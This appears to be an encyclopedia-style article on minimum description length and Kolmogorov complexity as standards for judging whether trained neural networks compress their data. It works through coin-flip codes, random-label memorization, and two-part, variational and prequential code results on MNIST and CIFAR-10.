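# Gap between trained neural networks and minimum description length solutions

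## Description length and the shortest solution

The minimum description length (MDL) principle favours the explanation of data that minimises the total number of bits needed to write down the explanation and the data encoded with it. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978, and it is now one of the standard formal versions of Occam's razor. A trained neural network is an explanation of data because it predicts its training examples. It may use a short rule to do this, or it may have stored the examples. The gap between a trained network and an MDL solution is the number of bits by which the network's total description exceeds that of the shortest known solution, with both written in the same code.

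### Probabilities as codelengths

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to every message a sender might transmit. Work on MDL uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a receiver can split a run of bits into messages without separators. For example, 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code for three letters, but 0, 10 and 01 do not, because 0 is the beginning of 01.

There are only two strings of one bit, four of two bits and eight of three, so a code that gives one message a short codeword must give others long ones. Similarly, a probability distribution with most of its weight on one outcome has little left for the rest. Kraft's inequality makes this analogy exact. A prefix code with lengths L(x) exists if and only if the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all messages is at most 1. So every probability distribution P has a matching code, in which the outcome x takes −log₂ P(x)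 bits, and every code has a matching distribution. Grünwald (2004) calls this the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. An outcome of probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, an outcome of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and a certain outcome takes 0 bits. Real codewords have whole-number lengths, but rounding adds at most one bit to an entire sequence, so researchers ignore it and count in fractions of a bit.

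If data come from a distribution P, the code that matches P is the shortest on average. A code for some other distribution Q produces longer messages on average, and their average length is the cross-entropy of P and Q. The loss that a classifier minimizes in training is also usually called cross-entropy. It is the sum, over all examples, of −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) points out that this sum is also the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the inputs and the model. (Most software uses natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 gives bits.) The baseline is the uniform code, which requires no learning or model and uses log₂ K bits per label because it treats all K possible labels as equally likely.

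### Paying for the model

A receiver does not normally have the model, so the sender must transmit it too. The simplest way is a two-part code, in which the sender first describes a hypothesis H in L(H) bits and then uses H to describe the data D in L(D|H) bits. The original MDL principle is to choose the H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H).

Suppose a coin is flipped 1,000 times and lands heads 900 times. The uniform code uses one bit per flip, or 1,000 bits in all. If sender and receiver both assume that heads has probability 0.9, each head takes 0.152 bits and each tail 3.32 bits, for a total of 469 bits. The sender must also transmit the bias, and the number of bits this takes depends on the precision. There are 1,001 possible counts of heads, so an exact frequency takes log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, but this is more precise than the data warrant. Grünwald shows that a grid with spacing of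 about 1/√n is enough for n observations. Here that means about 32 values, which can be encoded in 5 bits. On an evenly spaced grid of 32 values, the nearest to 0.9 is 28/31, or 0.903, and using it lengthens the encoded data by less than a tenth of a bit, so the total is 474 bits.

Now let the hypothesis be the sequence itself, a model that gives probability 1 to exactly the flips that occurred. The data then need no extra bits, but the model takes 1,000 bits to describe, so the total is no shorter than with the uniform code. This is a memorizing solution, which fits the data perfectly but doesn't compress them and gives no basis for predicting flip 1,001. The model with a bias of 0.9 fits less well, but it generalizes, and its total description is less than half as long.

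The sender and receiver must fix the code before the data arrive. Otherwise, a sender who had seen the flips could design a code in which this one sequence has the codeword "1". With a fixed code, at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all sequences can be encoded more than k bits shorter than their literal length, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on flips of a fair coin is below one in a million. A saving of 526 bits is therefore evidence that the coin is biased.

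The requirement leaves open which code to fix. The choice is easy for L(D|H) because the hypothesis supplies the probabilities. It is harder for L(H), and Grünwald acknowledges that the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another, which threatens to make the procedure arbitrary. The problem is less serious with large samples. For a wide variety of model classes, two-part MDL eventually settles on the true source under any code for hypotheses that stays the same as the sample grows, but the amount of data needed depends on the code.

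A prequential code avoids L(H) altogether because the sender never transmits a model. Both parties start from the same default and make the same prediction for the next item. The sender encodes the item using that prediction, and both parties then update on it. For the coin, they can use Laplace's rule, which sets the probability of heads to the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips so far plus two. The first flip takes 1 bit. If it is heads, a second head has probability 2/3 and takes 0.58 bits, and a third takes 0.42. The rule adds an extra head and tail to the counts because, with the raw frequencies, the first tail after a run of heads would have probability zero and an infinite codelength.

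The prequential total for the 1,000 flips is 474.4 bits, whatever order the heads came in. We can see why from a different code for the same data that gives exactly the same total. It sends the number of heads, which takes 10 bits, and then the position of the sequence in a list of all sequences with that many heads, which takes 464.4 bits. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) describes the general form of this code.

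| Code for 1,000 flips, 900 heads | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model that lists the flips | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Two-part, bias from 1,001 values | 10 | 469 | 479 |
| Two-part, bias from 32 values | 5 | 469 | 474 |
| Prequential, Laplace's rule | none sent | 474 | 474 |

The prequential code needs 5.4 bits more than the 469 bits that would be enough if the receiver already knew the final bias. This difference is the prequential regret. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, interpret it as the counterpart of L(H), the extra bits needed because the parameters are learned along the way. The regret is close to the 5 bits of the two-part code because, for well-behaved models, both methods add about ½ log₂ n bits per parameter.

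*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) lists the conditions for the formula: the best parameters must lie in the interior of the allowed range, the data must determine every one of them, and the estimates must concentrate as data accumulate. Blier and Ollivier observe that deep networks usually meet none of the conditions under which the codes agree. A network's two-part and prequential totals can therefore differ greatly, and neither can be calculated by counting the weights.

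### The shortest program

The codes for the coin can express only one kind of regularity, a bias. None of them could compress a sequence that alternated strictly between heads and tails, even though its rule is simpler. The most permissive description method is a general-purpose programming language, in which a description of some data is any program that prints the data and stops. The length of the shortest such program is the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the idea in the 1960s. A short program can compute the first million binary digits of π, so their Kolmogorov complexity is very low, even though an ordinary file compressor cannot shorten them.

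The shortest program in one language need not be the shortest in another. The invariance theorem states that, for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of a string's shortest programs differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. This is because a program in language A also runs in language B if it is preceded by an interpreter for A written in B. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) identifies the constant with the length of this interpreter, and cites Kolmogorov's expectation that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The theorem holds only for languages that do not waste space systematically. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a machine that accepts a program only if the sender writes it out twice. This machine can compute everything an ordinary machine can, but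 every string's complexity on it is twice as large.

A few hundred bits are negligible compared with a gigabyte of text, but they make up most of the 474-bit answer for the coin. They are a similarly large share of the total in any task whose best solution is short, so a figure in bits for such a task means little unless the reader knows which language or code was used.

The larger difficulty is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of at least one billion bits. The second program would need only the search routine, the complexity calculator and the number one billion, which together take up far less than a billion bits. But by definition, no program that short can print that string, so the complexity calculator cannot exist.

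The length of the shortest program that prints a string can still be approximated from above. Vitányi describes a procedure that runs every program up to a certain length for a certain number of steps, records the length of the shortest one that has printed the string, then allows more steps and checks again. The recorded length never increases, and it eventually reaches the true value. But nobody can tell when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet stop with the right output. No computable procedure approaches the value from below.

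Every published compression figure is therefore an upper bound. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that gzip reduces one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the best entry in a long-running compression contest reaches about 97 megabytes, both counting the size of the program. The second figure shows how loose the first bound was, but it doesn't limit how small a later figure could be. One may assume, as Vitányi has done in work on natural data, that such files contain mainly regularities that a good compressor can find, and nothing like the digits of π, which look random but can be generated by a short program. The best figure is then close to the shortest possible length, but the assumption has to come from knowledge of the data.

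Nobody knows the shortest description of photographs or English text. For some artificial tasks, such as addition or counting, people can write down a short exact solution, sometimes as a network with hand-set weights (a golden network). Even this solution is only the shortest one known.

### What gradient descent minimizes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image, into a probability for each possible label through many rounds of multiplication and addition. Training starts from random weights. At each step, gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss on some of the examples, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The training loss is the loss on the examples used to adjust the weights, and the test loss is the loss on examples not used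 in training. A network with a low training loss and a high test loss has fitted its training examples without finding a rule that covers new ones.

The training loss is the L(D|H) term of the two-part code, without the L(H) term. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, give the objective that Occam's razor would call for as the training loss plus the Kolmogorov complexity of the model. They note that nobody can minimize this sum directly because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed. Practitioners instead use rough substitutes for the complexity term, called regularization. The most common is weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights.

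Weight decay can be read as a codelength under a particular code. If the code for the weights assumes a normal distribution centred on zero, the number of bits needed for a weight at a given precision grows with its square. But the penalty is a crude measure of complexity. It is enormous for a network in which every weight equals 50, which takes one line to describe, and modest for a million small random weights, which have no short description. If ordinary training does find short solutions, the explanation must lie mostly outside the stated objective, in the architecture, the path gradient descent takes from its starting point, or the data.

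### Weights and the function they compute

One can describe a network by its weights or by the function they compute, and the second description may be much shorter. For example, reordering 1,000 interchangeable units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. There are 1,000! such orderings, so a plain list of the weights uses about 8,500 bits to record an order that doesn't affect the function.

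The weights and architecture determine the function, so the shortest description of the function is never longer than a description of the weights plus the fixed length of the program that runs the network. Yang and colleagues use an inequality of this kind in their proofs. A long list of weights is therefore weak evidence of a complicated function. Blier and Ollivier make the same point about encodings in general. A model has many encodings, some of them very wasteful, and for MDL it is enough that one is good. The prequential code is attractive partly because it doesn't require listing the weights. However, the receiver must run the same training procedure, so Elmoznino and colleagues add the length of that procedure to the total before treating it as a bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data.

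### Three comparisons

Claims that networks are "simple" or "compress" are based on quite different standards of comparison, and a network's doing well by one standard does not imply that it does well by the others.

The easiest gap is between the parameter count and the effective description length, meaning the shortest description anyone has found for a trained network that keeps its loss within a stated tolerance. Researchers obtain such descriptions by rounding or deleting weights, or estimate the length from the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of near-equivalent weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Large savings show that the original format was wasteful, but not necessarily that the network compresses its data. By Blier and Ollivier's arithmetic, a million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the uniform code uses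 for the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Shrinking that network tenfold would still leave its description too long to be useful for sending the labels, at about 19 times the length of the uniform code.

We can test whether a network compresses its data by comparing the total description length with the length under the uniform code. The total is either the length of the network plus the length of the data given the network, or the prequential codelength. If the total is well below the uniform codelength, the network has captured a regularity, by the counting argument for fair coins. A total above the uniform codelength shows only that this encoding failed, since a better encoding of the same network might succeed.

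The most demanding comparison is between the network's total description length and that of the shortest known solution under the same code. The difference is the gap, and a model can compress well and still leave one. If the sender of the 1,000 flips uses a heads probability of 25/31, about 0.81, the message takes 521 bits. This is little more than half of what the uniform code needs, but 47 bits more than the 474 needed with the better bias. This gap can be measured only because the better solution is known. No such solution is known for image labels or natural language, so a network's total there gives an upper bound on the optimum but does not measure the distance from it.

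### Real patterns

These comparisons interest philosophers because of a criterion that Dennett (1991) proposed in *Real Patterns*, as part of an argument about whether beliefs are real. His simpler example is a printed frame of 900 black and white dots, which takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. If the frame shows five black bars with a little noise, it takes far fewer bits to say "ten black, ten white, and so on" and add a list of exceptions, although with enough noise the exceptions use up the saving. On this account, a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the listing, whether or not anyone can produce it. Dennett notes in a footnote that giving each frame a short name does not avoid the problem, because a system with names for all possible frames needs names as long as the listing. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real Patterns and Indispensability*, have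 since derived a criterion in the same tradition from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints one string when given another. A trained network therefore proves that its data contain a pattern if its total description length is shorter than the listing. High accuracy on the training examples does not prove this, since a memorizing solution is also accurate on them. If a network fails to compress its data, there may still be a pattern, with a shorter description that training did not find.

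## Image labels, true and random

A network can store its training labels only if its weights can hold that much information and training can find weights that do so. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image classifiers meet both conditions. They gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a label drawn at random from the ten classes, then trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. One was a small version of Inception, a convolutional network (it applies the same small filters across the whole image) with 1,649,402 weights. It reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on new images, which is about chance. When trained on the true labels without regularization, the same design also reached 100% training accuracy, but it classified 85.75%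 of new images correctly.

Fully connected networks, which have no filters, fitted the random labels almost as well. Training on random labels took longer than training on the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. With only some of the CIFAR-10 labels randomized, the networks still fitted all of them, and accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. A network trained on partly random labels seems to combine a rule with a list of exceptions, like the short description of Dennett's noisy bars.

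These results were a problem for the standard theory of generalization, which is based on the whole class of functions that an architecture can compute. Under that theory, a good fit to the training data is evidence that a function will do well on new data only if the class is too inflexible to fit random labels. A class that can fit any labels would have fitted the training data whether or not there was anything to learn. The same architecture, optimizer and images led to good generalization with true labels and none with random labels, so no property of the architecture or optimizer alone can explain the difference. Regularization did not explain it either. Random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and Inception could fit random labels even with weight decay.

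Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs for n inputs of d numbers each. Their construction is essentially a lookup table. It maps each input to a point on a line and gives each of n units a threshold just below a different point. One more unit switches on at each successive point, and it can correct the output for that input. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as Inception has. Zhang and colleagues end by noting that nobody had found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple", and description length is an obvious candidate for such a measure.

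### Where the bits of random labels go

There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, or about 2^166,096, and there are enough short codewords for only a tiny fraction of them, as with flips of a fair coin. Blier and Ollivier prove this for any code, even one that uses the images. They show that n random labels from K classes take at least n log₂ K − δ − 1 bits with probability at least 1 − 2^(−δ). With δ = 20, random CIFAR-10 labels take at least 166,075 bits in all but one case in a million.

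A network that has fitted such labels must therefore contain them. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give the short proof. The network, together with whatever bits are needed to correct its predictions, is a description of the labels, so it cannot be shorter than their shortest description. Rearranging gives

bits in the network ≥ n log₂ K − bits for the labels given the network − a few bits.

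Inception made no errors on its random labels, so its weights held about 166,000 bits about them. This is a tenth of a bit per weight, though each weight is stored in 32 bits. (It is not the most that a network can store per parameter, which researchers have measured in language models.) The ImageNet network got 4.8% of its labels wrong. The uniform code takes 9.97 bits per label, and correcting the network's errors takes about 0.76, so the weights must have held the other 9.2 bits per label, or 11.8 million bits in all.

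Pruning and rounding cannot bring the effective description length of such a network below these figures without losing some of the labels. Lotfi and colleagues observed this limit when they trained networks of 500,000 weights on shuffled CIFAR-10 labels with a method that adjusts only a small number of parameters. The networks could not fit the labels when few parameters were adjusted, and once enough were adjusted to fit them, the compressed network was larger than the labels.

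The weights also capture some of the structure of the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that the main directions of variation in the weights line up with those in the image data, and that this explains why training on random labels can help a network learn a later task with real ones. The length of a code for the labels alone doesn't measure what the weights capture about the images, because the code treats the images as already known.

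### Sending the weights

Blier and Ollivier measured how much networks can compress true labels. Alice has a set of labeled images, Bob has only the images, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. The uniform code takes 3.32 bits per label, or 199 thousand bits (kbits) for the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST training set and 166 kbits for CIFAR-10. Alice can use fewer bits only by exploiting the relation between images and labels.

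With a two-part code, Alice sends the weights θ and then the labels, at a total cost of

L(θ) + Σ −log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of image i. At 32 bits per weight, L(θ) for accurate published networks comes to more than 8.6 million bits on MNIST and 428 million on CIFAR-10, over 40 and 2,500 times the length of the uniform code. Engineers who fit networks onto phones delete many of the weights, round the rest and retrain. The best such results that Blier and Ollivier cite still take more than 400 kbits and 14 million bits. These four figures leave out the second term of the sum, since the publications did not always give the final loss.

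*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to send far fewer numbers. The method sets a network's D weights to θ = θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of d numbers. Training adjusts only w. Alice and Bob can generate θ₀ and P from a shared random seed, so Alice sends only w. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. It is roughly the number of constraints the task places on the weights. For example, if the task is to choose 1,000 numbers so that each of ten groups has a given sum, there are ten constraints and the intrinsic dimension is ten.

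On MNIST, a fully connected network with 199,210 weights had an intrinsic dimension of about 750. LeNet, a small convolutional network with 44,426 weights, had one of about 290. Across 20 fully connected networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33. Li and colleagues conclude that extra weights mostly add ways of writing the same solution. But according to *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026), the measured intrinsic dimension depends on the optimizer and on how much extra loss the researcher tolerates, and pruned networks often reach a low loss with fewer parameters once retrained.

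At 32 bits per number, LeNet's weights take 9.28 kbits on MNIST and, with an intrinsic dimension of 2,900, 92.8 kbits on CIFAR-10. Both figures are below the uniform code, but again leave out the labels. If Bob used only the network's best guess for each image, correcting the wrong guesses would take about 47 kbits on MNIST at 90% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at the 70% accuracy that Blier and Ollivier list, corrections would take about 92 kbits, bringing the total to 184 kbits, which is longer than the uniform code. Using the network's full probabilities would probably take fewer bits, so these figures don't show whether this code compresses the CIFAR-10 labels.

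### Sending a distribution over weights

The exact value of many weights hardly matters, and the variational code takes advantage of this. In place of a single value for each weight, Alice chooses a distribution β over weights, which is wide where precision is unimportant. She and Bob have agreed in advance on a default distribution α. The codelength is

KL(β‖α) + the average over β of Σ −log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

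The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂ β(θ)/α(θ) over weights drawn from β. It is small if β stays close to the default, α. Alice still has to send one particular θ, but in the "bits-back" argument she uses the bits of another message to choose it. Once Bob has the labels, he can work out β and recover that message, so those bits are not wasted.

Blier and Ollivier trained a fully connected network on MNIST to minimize a variational codelength, which counts the bits needed to encode the weights as well as the labels. With the true labels, the total fell below the uniform codelength, and about half of it was information in the weights. With random labels, the total settled at the uniform codelength, with no information in the weights. Memorizing a random label saves 3.32 bits on the data but adds at least as many to the weights, so it does not shorten the total.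 This result holds only for the network trained with the variational objective, though Blier and Ollivier take it as evidence that networks that overfit random labels have no information in their parameters. Ordinary training does not count the bits in the weights, and a network that has fitted random labels must store all of the labels' bits.

In the paper's text and appendix, the best variational codes take 24.1 kbits on MNIST, with 95.5% test accuracy, and 89.0 kbits on CIFAR-10, with 61.6%. The main table instead gives 22.2 kbits and 98.2% for MNIST, and 66.5% accuracy for CIFAR-10. These codes compress the labels, but the networks are small and much less accurate than those from ordinary training. Taken alone, these results could suggest that accurate networks cannot compress their data.

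### The prequential code

The prequential code produced a very different result. Blier and Ollivier applied it to blocks of labels because retraining after every label would have taken too long.

1. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a training procedure with a stopping rule, a random seed and the block boundaries.
2. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code.
3. Both train a network on all the labels sent so far. Their seeds match, so they obtain identical weights.
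4. Alice encodes the next block with this network's probabilities and Bob decodes it. They return to step 3 until there are no labels left.

If the first block has t₁ labels, the total is

t₁ log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p(labels in the next block | network trained on all earlier blocks).

For CIFAR-10, the block boundaries were at 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960 labels. The first block took 33 bits, and a network trained on 40,960 images encoded the last 9,040 labels. With the best network, the total was 45.3 kbits, or 0.91 bits per label, which is 27% of the uniform code. On MNIST the total was 4.10 kbits, or 0.07 bits per label, about 2% of the uniform code. These networks classified 93.3% of new CIFAR-10 images and 99.5% of new MNIST images correctly.

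It is not clear why the variational code did so much worse, given that its training objective is the codelength itself. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimization may have been poor, that the simple distributions they allowed for β may have been too far from the ideal one, or that even the ideal one may give a longer code than the prequential method. They doubt that the default distribution was the cause, because changing it made little difference.

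The prequential code does poorly at first because a large network trained on very few examples predicts badly, often with great confidence. On CIFAR-10, the code length per label did not drop below that of the uniform code until about 1,000 labels, and the total code length did not do so until 5,000. Alice can reduce this early excess by switching between models. She tries several on each block, uses the best and tells Bob which one it was. Switching between the uniform code, a small network and a large one trained in two ways cut the CIFAR-10 total to 34.6 kbits. Switching between copies of a single network stopped after different amounts of training did nearly as well, at 34.9 kbits, and identifying the stopping point takes only a few bits per block. The MNIST total hardly changed, at 4.05 kbits.

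Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, improved the bounds further. They keep training a single network as new labels arrive and mix in earlier examples so that it does not forget them. They also adjust a number that scales the network's confidence, using each new batch after encoding it and before training on it. This reduces the extra bits caused by early overconfidence. Their totals, converted from natural logarithms, are 3.0 kbits for MNIST and 31.9 kbits for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 total is only 8% shorter than the switching code's, although the paper, which compares it with the earlier 45.3 kbits, calls the improvement large. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the total is 126 kbits, against 332 under the uniform code. For ImageNet it is 2.8 million bits, against 12.8 million.

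| Code | MNIST, kbits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kbits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| 32-bit weights (weights only) | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed networks (weights only) | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace (weights only) | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
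| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |
| Prequential, Bornschein and colleagues | 3.0 | 99.5% | 31.9 | 94.2% |

Much of the progress came from training methods. With the same images and labels, Bornschein and colleagues shortened one CIFAR-10 network's code from 46.7 to 33.6 kbits by adding the confidence adjustment, changing how the filters are scaled, and slightly softening the training labels. The 2018 figure of 45.3 kbits was therefore well above the shortest possible description, and there is no reason to think that 31.9 kbits is close to it.

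### Does a short code mean a simple network?

Blier and Ollivier conclude that a large number of parameters does not prevent compression, and their measurements support this. Networks that looked thousands of times too big for the data can encode the CIFAR-10 labels in about a fifth of the bits that the uniform code takes. No code could do that for random labels, so the length of the encoded labels separates the two cases that Zhang and colleagues compared. A short code for the labels does not by itself show that the trained network is simple.

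With the prequential code, Bob gets the final network by decoding all the labels and training on them. So 45.3 kbits are enough to specify the network, but only if Bob already has the training program and the images, which take up 1.2 billion bits. Under the same conditions, 166 kbits are enough to specify the Inception network that memorized random labels, because Alice can send the labels with the uniform code and let Bob train. This is about 1/300 of the 53 million bits that the network's weights occupy. Any network that Bob can retrain therefore has a description much shorter than its list of weights, whether or not it has learned a rule.

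A full description of the labels also has to include the program that defines and trains the network, which is probably longer than the 4.10 kbits (512 bytes) that the MNIST labels take. The comparison with the uniform code still holds as long as Alice and Bob fixed the program before seeing the labels. Selection among network designs cannot account for a saving of over 100 kbits. Researchers have spent years refining image classifiers on these same datasets, so the program may already contain information about the labels, but choosing the best of a million designs contributes at most 20 bits.

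The prequential code measures how quickly a network learns, so two networks that end up with nearly the same predictions can have different prequential codelengths. Bornschein and colleagues made colour images by superimposing three MNIST digits, one each in red, green and blue, and labelled each image with its red digit. They trained one network on the red channel alone, one on red and green, and one on all three. After 100,000 examples the three networks predicted almost equally well, and none was clearly more accurate on new images. But the code for the red-only network was about 430 bits shorter. Most of that difference came from the first 2,000 examples, before the other two networks had learned to ignore the irrelevant digits.

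Lotfi and colleagues tested simplicity more directly with a code that includes the weights. They trained in a random subspace, as Li and colleagues had done, but rounded the d numbers to a few learned levels and gave more common levels shorter codewords. Their best networks took about 3.1 kbits to encode for MNIST and 9.8 kbits for CIFAR-10. Even with the bits needed to encode the CIFAR-10 labels given the network, the total was well below the length of the uniform code. When they used pruning instead of a random subspace, the networks took much longer descriptions, 53 kbits for MNIST and 473 kbits for CIFAR-10.

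A short description of this kind comes with a guarantee. There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of the networks they specify fits the training data well by luck. If the code was fixed beforehand, then with probability 1 − δ every network that takes k bits satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With k = 9,800, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the true error is at most 26 percentage points above the training error. With k = 166,000, as for a network that has memorized random labels, the margin is over 100 points, so the bound gives no information about the true error. Lotfi and colleagues use a tighter version of this bound to guarantee an error of at most 58.2% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives an error of 90%.

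These results prove that short solutions exist and that gradient descent can find them when it is confined to a small subspace, but not that ordinary training ends at one. The 93% networks are different from the compressed ones, and Lotfi and colleagues don't settle whether a bound for a compressed network can be extended to an uncompressed one. Their bounds also favour smaller networks, although larger ones usually generalize better. The result also depends on what Bob already has. If he starts with a network trained on ImageNet, the description for CIFAR-10 shrinks slightly, to 8.2 kbits, and the guaranteed error drops to 35.1%, but the description length excludes the bits in the ImageNet network.

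Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to the whole idea of explaining generalization by the simplicity of a single network. They point out that the classical theorems are about the size of a class of functions, and that a small class can consist entirely of complicated functions. They also raise the difficulty that Grünwald acknowledged, that description length depends on the code. The number of parameters is no better as a guide. The curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, but by choosing α one can fit arbitrary labels on as many points as one likes. (In bits this is no mystery, because the digits of α have to hold the labels.)

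They accept that bounds like those of Lotfi and colleagues apply to individual networks. But such a bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to have short descriptions under the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. Lotfi and colleagues defend it by pointing to the large amount of structure in real datasets. The measurements show that image labels are compressible under codes that assume a particular architecture and training method, and the guarantee follows from that. The objection still seems right as far as explanation goes, because calling the networks simple does not explain why those codes suit photographs so well.

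### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues (October 2026) set out to prove that the prequential regret, which they interpret as the part of the codelength due to the network, bounds the length of an actual description of the network. The regret is R = L_preq − L̂, where L_preq is the prequential codelength and L̂ is the codelength of the labels under the final network. If the final network fits its training data almost perfectly, L̂ is close to zero and R is nearly equal to L_preq.

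Their theorem uses a distribution T over trained weights. Suppose we fix the images X, draw labels Y from their true distribution, train a network and record its weights θ, and then repeat this many times. T(θ | X) is the frequency with which each setting of the weights turns up. The theorem states that, on average,

R ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y) + KL(P‖Q_preq).

H(θ | X) is the average number of bits needed to specify the weights in the code that matches T. H(θ | X, Y) is the part due to randomness in training and is zero if the random seed is fixed. The last term is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the labels with the prequential predictions instead of the true label probabilities P. It is never negative, so the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the weights under T.

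The proof requires the final network to give the training labels at least the probability T(Y | X, θ), which is how confidently one could infer the labels from the weights. R is the logarithm of the ratio between the final network's probability for the labels and the prequential probability. The condition allows T(Y | X, θ) to replace the final network's probability, Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about the weights, and averaging gives the result. Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when a network fits its data almost perfectly and many different labellings would have led to the same weights. It fails for networks that underfit, and it can fail for those that memorize so strongly that their weights identify the labels.

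Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network, and there is some reason to doubt it. Changing one label changes the gradients, and with 32-bit weights this would probably change the final weights too. The weights would then identify the labels, at least in principle. T(Y | X, θ) is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the same proof without the condition shows that the full codelength L_preq is an upper bound on the description length. For a nearly interpolating network, L_preq and R are almost equal, so dropping the condition makes little difference to the bound.

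The choice of T matters more. With a fixed seed, the images and labels determine the weights, so H(θ | X) cannot exceed the uncertainty about the labels given the images. If every photograph had one indisputable label, H(θ | X) would be zero bits, however intricate the network. Alice and Bob could not use a code that achieves this length, because they would need to know the true label probabilities to construct it. The theorem therefore makes precise the idea that the regret contains a description of the network, but this description is short relative to what the training procedure usually produces and may not be short in an ordinary code.

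Yang and colleagues then derive a bound on test error from the regret, but for deterministic training the bound excludes no outcome, whatever the regret. Their description of the network also has to specify which of the m + n examples were used for training, so the bound rules out only outcomes less likely than one particular split of the examples. Suppose the network gets every training label right and all n test labels wrong. The chance that a random split separates the examples this way is exactly the chance of one particular split, so the bound allows even this outcome.

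The evidence that regret is related to generalization is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the depth, weight decay, batch size and seed, and divided each training run into up to 40 blocks. Among the networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the regret per label had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training and test data, whether they measured it in loss or in errors. An existing estimate of how much information the weights contain about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors. On CIFAR-100, with 99 networks, the correlations for regret were again above 0.9. Three of these networks, all severely underfitted with training accuracies below 25%, had a negative regret, which cannot bound any description length.

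The high correlations are partly built into the definitions. Each block consists of examples that the network has not yet trained on, so the prequential codelength per label is an average of losses on unseen data. About half of the labels are coded after the network has trained on roughly half of the data or more, so their losses should be close to the final test loss. The regret per label is this average minus the final training loss, and the generalization gap is the test loss minus the same training loss. (Excess description length, a related measure, subtracts the test loss from the prequential codelength instead.) Two quantities defined this way would be strongly correlated even if description length had nothing to do with why networks generalize.

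## Linguistic probes and fine-tuning

The codes for image labels started from raw pixels, so the network had to learn everything about the images. Suppose Bob instead has the internal activations of a network already trained on other data. The labels may then take far fewer bits to encode, and the saving shows how much of the necessary learning that network had already done. Researchers use this idea to find out what information the layers of a language model contain, and a similar one to measure how much a model learns when its training continues on a new task.

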